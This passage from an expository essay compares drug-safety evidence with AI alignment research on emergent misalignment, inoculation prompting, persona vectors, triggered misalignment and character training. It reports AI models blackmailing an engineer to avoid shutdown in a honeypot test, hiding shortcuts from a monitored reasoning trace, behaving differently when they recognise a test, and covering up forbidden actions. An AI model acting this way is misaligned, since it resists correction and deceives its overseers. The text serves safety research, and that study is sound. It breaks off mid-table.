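Small effects are much harder to detect. If the drugs had raised deaths by a tenth, from 3.5% to 3.85%, the difference in a trial of CAST's size would have been about a third of the standard error. The organisers would have needed about 46,000 patients to make it twice the standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. A drug with an effect that small could still kill thousands of people if millions took it.

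Trials also miss rare harms. If a reaction affects a proportion p of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients contains no case is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of recording no cases of a reaction that affects one in 10,000. If a million people later took the drug, about a hundred would have the reaction. Even for a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of recording no cases is 5%. A six-month trial also cannot reveal harm that takes five years to develop.

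Some approvals still rest on proxies. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can accept an effect on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, such as the shrinking of a tumour, and the company must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. RAPS's *Researchers call on FDA to get tough* describes a study of the 146 drugs approved this way between 1992 and 2020. The researchers warned that several had stayed on the market for years without completed confirmatory trials, and that some trials had failed to confirm a benefit. For patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, earlier access may be worth the risk, but CAST shows how large that risk can be.

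Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approving them. Drug Discovery and Development's *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* reports on a study that counted three withdrawals, 61 prominent new label warnings and 59 other safety notices. The FDA took these actions a median of 4.2 years after approving the drug. One of the withdrawn drugs, the psoriasis treatment Raptiva, increased the risk of a rare, fatal brain infection. Drugs given accelerated approval were among those more likely to need such action.

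## Fine-tuning on narrow data and its wide effects on language models

Training a language model, like taking a drug, can have unexpected side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Researchers have since found several ways to suppress it. Some require only a test for bad behaviour, some require a guess about what the model would otherwise learn, and others require a partial reading of its internal activity.

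### The insecure code experiment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a reply containing insecure code. The users had not asked for the security flaws, and the replies did not mention them. After fine-tuning, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

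The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had chosen because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, which better indicates how often the model misbehaved in general. When the researchers made the prompts look more like coding tasks, the rate on the eight questions rose from about 20% to 65%.

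Betley's team also trained two control models. One was trained on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its data explicitly asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The flawed code therefore cannot be the whole cause of the misalignment, because the second control was trained on the same answers as the model that became misaligned.

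There seems to be no published prediction of this result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) calls it surprising, because people would naturally describe the training task as producing insecure code but the outcome as being generally evil. GPT-4o showed the same effect after training on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not cause the effect.

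Insecure code does not affect every model this way. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models with downloadable weights on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Bad advice has a stronger effect. All 12 became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, though some of the test questions were also about safety and harm. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of unrelated prompts after training on medical, financial or sports data.

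### What the training data left open

Consider three rules that the model could have learned:

| Rule | Fits the data if nobody asks for flaws | Fits the data if users ask for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Help the user | no | yes |
| Put flaws in code, but otherwise help | yes | yes |
| Harm the user | yes | yes |

If users in the training examples do not ask for flaws, insecure code is inconsistent with "help the user" but fits both a rule limited to code and a broader rule of acting maliciously on any subject. More insecure code would not distinguish between these two rules, just as more red squares could not show whether a network had learned "red" or "square". The model's malicious answers on other subjects show that its prior gave substantial weight to the broader rule. If users do ask for flaws, "help the user" also fits, and earlier training had already made that rule by far the most likely.

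According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Soligo and colleagues found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to a model's parameters than learning the narrow rule, and is also more stable. This may be surprising, because the narrow rule describes the training task more closely, but it resembles the bias towards simple functions found in smaller networks.

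There is also evidence that the malicious character exists in the model before fine-tuning. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks these activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten features had especially strong control over misalignment, and the strongest was one they named "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

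Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origin of similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona it studied before training any misaligned model, so fine-tuning could not have created that persona.

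Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains far less information than a written reply, so the scores probably didn't teach the model a detailed malicious character from scratch.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Erosion may contribute, but it cannot explain this case. Either way, the result depends on both the new data and what the model retains from earlier training.

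Knowledge of the model before fine-tuning might therefore have helped researchers predict its misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Unlike Betley's team, they already knew that misalignment was the outcome to predict.

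### Remedies that need only a test

A developer can sometimes avoid misalignment by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps and tested each copy on the coding task and for misalignment. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the last copy before misalignment appeared had learned 93% of the task on average. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service did not give access to such copies, so they made the training steps smaller instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

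Checking a model for misalignment during fine-tuning, and stopping when it appears, is a form of feedback, much like adjusting a lithium dose by blood test. It requires no theory of why the model changes. It works less well when the task and the side effect are closely related. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared, on average, once a model had learned 39% of the task, and no model could learn 90% of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an avoidable artefact of overtraining, which is too strong given their own medical results.

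The remedy also depends on what the developer tests. Only 5 of the 15 affected runs showed both untruthfulness and general misalignment, which were measured separately. A developer who tested for only one of these problems could easily have missed the other.

Another remedy is to train the model again on good answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The examples did not have to be about the behaviour the researchers wanted to correct.

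### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published a less resource-intensive way to prevent misalignment during training, which both teams called *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer leaves the bad answers in the training data but adds an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model.

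Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English, but still often in capitals. If the instruction is about capitals instead, the model later uses normal capitalization, but still often answers in Spanish.

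The method works because training changes a model less when it already expects the training answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the bad one with probability *p*. The usual loss is −ln *p*, and its gradient with respect to the score separating the two answers has size

1 − *p*.

If the model gives the bad answer a probability of 1%, training pushes it towards that answer with a strength of 0.99, which is one minus the probability. An instruction that raises the probability to 90% reduces the push to 0.1. Much of the behaviour then comes from the instruction, which the developer later removes.

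To counter emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misalignment from three training sets, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein report a drop from about 20% to 3% for one model, GPT-4.1-mini. In one of the three sets, the answers merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Although nothing in those answers is evil, training on them caused misalignment, and the instruction suppressed it. The instruction therefore has to match what the model would learn from the data, which may differ from what a person sees in them.

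The wording has to describe the unwanted trait. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not. Tan's team also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated it against speaking Spanish. The same method worked less well with Alice, who spoke in capitals.

This also explains the control in which users asked for insecure code. Their requests were already a form of inoculation.

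Wichers and colleagues tested whether developers could choose good instructions without a theory of the model. They measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and compared this with how well that instruction prevented the behaviour when used in training. In four experiments the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90. The test did not help with one model that did not reliably follow instructions, because none of the candidates brought out the behaviour.

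Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programs that cheated by passing the visible test and failing others. With two of four inoculation instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In another experiment, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond". They also stress that developers must know which behaviour they want to prevent. Inoculation would not have helped Betley's team before they discovered emergent misalignment.

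Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to 90% when models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning.

### Persona vectors and concept ablation

A persona vector, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can obtain one automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. They can then use the vector to monitor the trait, strengthen or weaken it in a finished model, or prevent a model from acquiring it in training.

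Kaczér and colleagues describe how to calculate a vector for "evil". The model answers the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. Another model checks that the answers differ as intended. If **h**₊ and **h**₋ are the average activations at one layer under the two instructions, the vector is

**e** = mean(**h**₊) − mean(**h**₋).

During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer:

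**h**′ = **h** + α**e**.

A developer can inoculate a model through its activations instead of its prompt, by adding a vector for evil during training so that the model doesn't learn to be evil. Suppose, in a simplified case, that the model can fit the training data only if its activations move two units in the evil direction. Without the added vector, training changes the parameters until they produce those two units. If the developer supplies the two units, the parameters don't need to change, and removing the vector after training returns the activations to where they started.

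Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Casademunt and colleagues, blocks the unwanted direction. If **v** is a direction of length one that represents the unwanted concept, CAFT replaces the activations with

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**.

Removing an unwanted direction of (1, 0) from activations of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Training cannot use the blocked direction, so it has to fit the data another way. Developers usually block several directions together and remove the block after training. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut misalignment about tenfold on the two models that Casademunt's team tested. The method required a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret the autoencoder's features.

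Both methods need a direction that has the right effect on behaviour, but not a complete account of how the model works. Such a direction can also affect things the developer wants to keep. Kaczér and colleagues found that persona vectors worked very well at preventing misalignment when models learned from written examples, but in reinforcement learning the vectors could stop models from learning the task at all. The vectors also made it harder to teach narrow behaviours that a customer might legitimately want, such as producing flawed code for a security class.

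### Misalignment that needs a trigger

The figures for these remedies come only from tests that researchers thought to run. Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies with prompts that resembled the training data. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt contained certain cues, a pattern the researchers called conditional misalignment.

The first remedy was to mix insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an argument by Minder and colleagues that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic and that researchers should add such harmless material. The mixture rules out "harm the user" as a general rule, since the model sees many helpful answers. But "harm the user when the prompt looks like a coding task" still fits all the training data. To bring out the behaviour, Dubiński's team asked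 the ordinary test questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 10% ordinary conversations to the insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Later training on 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Having users ask for insecure code | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

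Later training on ordinary conversations was by far the most successful of these, but the small rate that remained was still about ten times the rate without the cue. The last row shows an effect in GPT-4.1 that the reassuring control in the original experiment had not detected. The corresponding rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

The cues that trigger misaligned answers can be quite remote from the training task. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

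Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that some instructions could bring back the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that even harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could do so in an inoculated GPT-4.1. The same instructions did not produce misalignment in a model trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without an instruction, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When given the inoculation instruction again, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any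 unexpected characters", so a developer who added this as a safeguard could have caused the behaviour it forbade. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only wording very similar to it brought the behaviour back.

These experiments were small and used deliberately bad data, and none used full reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues found less misalignment when they made training more like Anthropic's. In one test with the inoculation instruction present, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6%. In another, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in a similar earlier run without it. However, in a more realistic setting, MacDiarmid's team found that safety training on conversations removed misalignment from conversations, but up to 70% of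 it remained when the models carried out tasks as agents.

Developers can test for the likely cues if they know which examples were bad, but otherwise they have little chance of guessing them. The remedies can therefore keep behaviour within limits on familiar prompts without showing that it will stay there on unfamiliar ones, much as good harvests didn't show that a crop would resist race T.

### Inoculation adapters

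*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to remove such triggers. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer can add to a model and train without changing the original parameters. The developer first trains one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freezes it and adds a second adapter, which learns the task from data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits. Finally, the developer discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

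The first adapter has the same role as an inoculation instruction, but users cannot restore it by typing a similar instruction. Riché and colleagues tested instructions that negated the original inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its important words. In three experiments, these instructions often brought out the unwanted trait after inoculation prompting, but none became a new trigger with the simplest kind of adapter. An automated search for other triggers also found none, which they call weak evidence that such triggers are absent or much rarer.

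Adapters also work when a prompt cannot bring out the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, the training answers were French text in a cipher the model did not know. The developer wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because no instruction could make the model use the cipher. The adapter first learned the cipher from other examples, and the model then learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

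The developer needs examples of the trait but does not have to know how the model represents it. Examples from an unrelated collection of text worked about as well as closely matched ones. A random adapter of the same size had little effect, so the benefit came from the trait that the trained adapter carried.

The simplest adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly, but the model also learned less of what the developer wanted. Two other, more complicated versions preserved more of the wanted behaviour but also brought back some of the triggers. Across nine experiments, adapters offered a better average trade-off than inoculation prompting, persona vectors or CAFT, but the margins of error were too wide to establish how much better.

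### What a look inside adds

A correct observation about a model's internals can still lead to the wrong change, as research on editing facts shows. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines MEMIT, a method that changes a fact by altering parameters in the layers where interpretability research found that models look up information about a subject. Suppose an editor wants a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit fits two rules, "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "answer 'Rome' whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up". MEMIT tends to produce the second. When asked a different question about the same subject, edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70 to 75% of cases.

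Other choices can also outweigh the intended bias. A later method, MEMIT-LTI, added three groups of constraints based on how models retrieve facts, but Ye and colleagues got better results on every measure from plain MEMIT by lowering one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01. Most earlier teams had copied the higher value because it was fast and the edit still succeeded. Knowing how models retrieve facts was useful, but neither that knowledge nor a successful edit was enough to determine what the model would do elsewhere.

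These experiments change single facts, so they do not directly show how well interpretability can shape a disposition. More encouragingly, edited models often combined the new fact with others correctly when Ye and colleagues questioned them in an ordinary chat. After one kind of edit, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66 out of 100, compared with 6 before. It usually reasoned step by step, which it could already do, and the editors did not need to understand that ability in detail.

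For preventing emergent misalignment, inside knowledge has not yet shown a clear advantage over outside knowledge. Kaczér and colleagues compared five kinds of defence, including persona vectors and inoculation prompting, and got the best overall results by adding carefully chosen ordinary examples. To choose them, they deliberately trained some misaligned models and compared how well these and an aligned model predicted each example's answer. If L_mis and L_al are the average losses per word fragment, the score is essentially

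(L_mis − L_al) / L_al.

An answer with a loss of 1.5 under the misaligned models and 1.0 under the aligned one scores 0.5. The two kinds of model disagree most on high-scoring examples, so these examples serve the same purpose as the blue squares, but nobody has to name the feature that separates the rules. The method requires the probabilities that models assign to answers, but no interpretation of their activations. However, it still mixes good data with bad, which Dubiński and colleagues showed can hide misalignment until a cue triggers it.

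Reading the activations may be more useful for finding problems than for preventing them. Wang and colleagues could tell their aligned and misaligned models apart by the activity of the toxic persona feature, which sometimes rose before the models' answers to test questions showed any misalignment. A developer who saw such a rise could stop training or test more widely. A low reading would be weaker evidence that a model is aligned, because the feature might stay inactive until a prompt contains the right cue.

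## Training a language model's character

Inoculation and similar methods stop a model from picking up one unwanted trait. Developers also want a model to have a generally good character, so that it behaves well in situations its training didn't cover. Researchers at Anthropic tried several ways of giving Claude such a character. Training it on cases much like their test improved its test score but not its behaviour elsewhere. Data that looked nothing like the test worked better, for reasons the researchers had partly guessed.

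### The blackmail test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault it had found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

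Researchers call a scenario like this a honeypot because it offers the model a tempting way to misbehave. Two other honeypots gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first considered three explanations. Claude's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or the safety training might not have covered these situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When it faced a dramatic situation and had the means to act, the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do.

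The evidence fits this account but does not quite prove it. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had another name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name. In a scaled-down rerun of the later training, misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that this training was not teaching the behaviour. But the rerun concentrated on safety data, so it is weaker evidence about the training in other skills.

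### Cases like the test, and advice to other people

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, kept about 10,000 answers in which the model did not misbehave, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although every example showed the right behaviour in a very similar situation, the average rate of misbehaviour on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%.

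The researchers then changed how the model produced the training answers. They gave it extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and removed these instructions before training. Training on the new answers worked much better. The model behaved well in both sets of answers, but in the new set it more often explained its ethical reasons.

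| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

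In the advice data, the model only discusses a dilemma that someone else faces. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut off more of the network without human approval. The model discusses the risks and suggests faster ways to get approval, but leaves the people responsible for the grid to choose the threshold. It has no tools and nothing to gain. Even so, this data matched the result of the largest honeypot set with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

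In the last step of preparing the advice data, a fresh copy of Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the choice of situation was not enough by itself.

The researchers also trained the model on well-behaved answers preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing, and this reduced misbehaviour further. This is inoculation in reverse, because training pushes harder towards an answer when the model assigns it a lower probability. If the instruction lowers the probability of a good answer from 80% to 20%, the push towards that answer rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

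### Why the audits disagreed with the test

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour outside the honeypots. Training on cases like the honeypots did not improve results on this assessment. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour.

The red-square problem suggests why. A model trained on thousands of honeypots may have learned the rule "resist temptation in scenes like this" or the rule "act on these principles everywhere". Both rules fit the training data and would produce a good score on the honeypot test, so the score can't distinguish them. The wider assessment includes situations where the two rules lead to different behaviour.

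The advice data contain no scenes in which the model itself is tempted, so a rule about such scenes could not explain the good answers. Another narrow rule, "recommend good conduct to others", could explain them, but a model that had learned only this rule would have no reason to behave better when it was itself threatened. The honeypot test could therefore count against that rule, but only because the researchers had kept honeypots out of the training data.

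Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Anthropic also reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in the test. This is weak evidence of good character in Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained that model on honeypots too.

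The experiments with Sonnet 4 do not completely isolate the cause either. The advice answers went through the constitutional rewrite, but the honeypot answers apparently did not, and honeypot answers of the same quality might have generalized better. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it. The researchers compared many versions of their datasets by honeypot score, much as a breeder compares birds by weight, so they could have selected changes that raised the score without improving character. A separate assessment guards against this, as long as developers don't also use it to choose datasets.

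### Documents and stories

The researchers reasoned that if the trouble came from pretraining, more text of the kind used in pretraining might correct it. They started from a base model, which has been pretrained but has not yet learned to act as an assistant, and trained it on documents Claude had written about its constitution. These included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, some critical of the constitution. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary conversations so that it could take the test.

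The researchers expected this to work for three reasons. The documents explained the reasoning behind good behaviour, as the advice data had. They would also change what the model expected an AI to be like. Finally, they would give the model a detailed picture of one character, so that later training on a few of that character's traits might bring out the rest. Harmful traits can spread in a similar way, as in emergent misalignment, where training on bad code made a model malicious in general.

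Training on a collection of documents totalling over 300 million tokens, including some stories, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With more emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, the rate fell from 65% to 19%. These models started much higher than Sonnet 4 because they had little other safety training. The stories did not involve blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated what the AI was thinking and why. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

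The researchers wrote these stories to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism, but they don't know whether other stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. They also can't fully explain why the model learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. They guess that a model mostly learns facts from documents and learns how to use those facts from conversations.

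A model might learn to recite its constitution without following it. The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which is mildly reassuring. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference, so even a well-trained model had not fully adopted the character described to it.

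A smaller experiment shows how hard it is to guess which features of the data matter. The researchers took ordinary safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added varied background instructions and descriptions of tools. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the honeypots improved faster than with the plain exercises. Kutasov and colleagues call the result surprising, though it makes some sense if the model had learned to behave well only in conversations without tools.

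The researchers therefore knew only a little about the prior before they began. They had a rough idea of where the bad behaviour came from and which way certain data would push it, but they could not predict the size of any effect, and the remedy that seemed most direct worked less well than they had hoped. To compensate, they ran many quick experiments and used a test that was unlike most of the training data. They say their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tried.

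### How long trained values last

Developers continue to train a model after teaching it values, and this later training might erase them. To test this, Kutasov's team prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and then gave all four reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start still behaved better at the end. However, the reinforcement learning exercises were about avoiding harm, so they supported the same values as the documents. A harder test would use later training that was unrelated to those values or rewarded the opposite.

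In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether a trained value lasts through later, unrelated training. They chose compassion for animals because ordinary safety training barely covers it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animal welfare as normal for a helpful AI and good for results, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Next, they trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. Another model then scored the copies' answers to 26 questions about new situations, such as a dilemma in farming or city planning.

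| Later training on unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents gave a large advantage at first, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 unrelated examples and nearly all of it after 5,000. The remaining advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

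These scores reflect more than compassion. The second copy gained about 11 points from lessons that never mentioned animals, probably because it got better at answering this kind of question. The comparison between the two types of data is also uneven, since the first copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. The relevant finding is the drop from 76.8% to 47.9% in a single model, which does not depend on that comparison.

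Other results conflict with this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that reinforcement learning with a general reward for helpfulness did not reduce compassion, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written examples reduced it greatly. In another experiment, documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, and this effect did survive later fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues, whom they cite, found that values from documents lasted through fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the conflict, because Tice's team started from base models while they started from a model that already followed instructions. This can't be the whole explanation, since one of their own experiments started from a base model and still showed a large loss.

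The scale was tiny by industry standards, and values taught with hundreds of millions of tokens may last longer. But nobody seems able to predict which kind of later training will erode a value. A developer who needs a value in the finished model therefore has to measure it again after every stage, as breeders re-estimate heritability when selection changes the flock.

### A penalty on written reasoning

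Remeasuring a value works only if training has not made the measurement unreliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

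*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, cheating-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty was the cause. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought that cheating was declining, much as doctors before the CAST trial assumed that fewer extra heartbeats meant a safer heart.

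Kutasov and colleagues object to training on honeypots for a similar reason. Such training removes the behaviour where developers look for it, but may leave it elsewhere.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its aims

Seven months after Kutasov's results, another group at Anthropic was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions.

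The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov's team found some training that carried over well and some that did not, and a developer who tries many kinds of training can expect plenty of failures. The accounts differ on how encouraging the successes are. Kutasov's figures are more informative than a general remark, but they come mostly from a few honeypots and one broader assessment. Lindsey's team investigates what models do wrong in training and in use, so its work covers situations that no one designed as a test.

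The team spent years seeking a complete model, trying to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. It has now turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes some of the setbacks: different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to stand for "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion.

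The other reasons are more urgent. Developers need to catch misbehaviour as it happens and find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful for this, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

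The change of plan shows that a team well placed to build a complete model does not expect to finish it soon enough to help with the systems now in use, but it does not show that such a model is unnecessary.

One of the partial tools translates a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward. The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model believed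 it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, which would make honeypot scores a poor guide to character. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports one study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of the expected error, which is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for choosing between models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each one.

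## What the cases share, and which lessons carry over to advanced AI

In each case, people steered something they only partly understood. The table shows what they knew at the start and how they found and corrected their mistakes.

| Case | What people knew beforehand | What they measured | Time to correct an error | Could they undo the harm? | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's amplifier | The direction of its response, and an accurate feedback path | Its output, continuously | A fraction of a second | Yes | At first, the exact condition for oscillation |
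| The X-15's adaptive controller | A workable range of gains | Turn rates and signs of oscillation | Seconds | Not in flight | The effect of electrical noise from an untested experiment |
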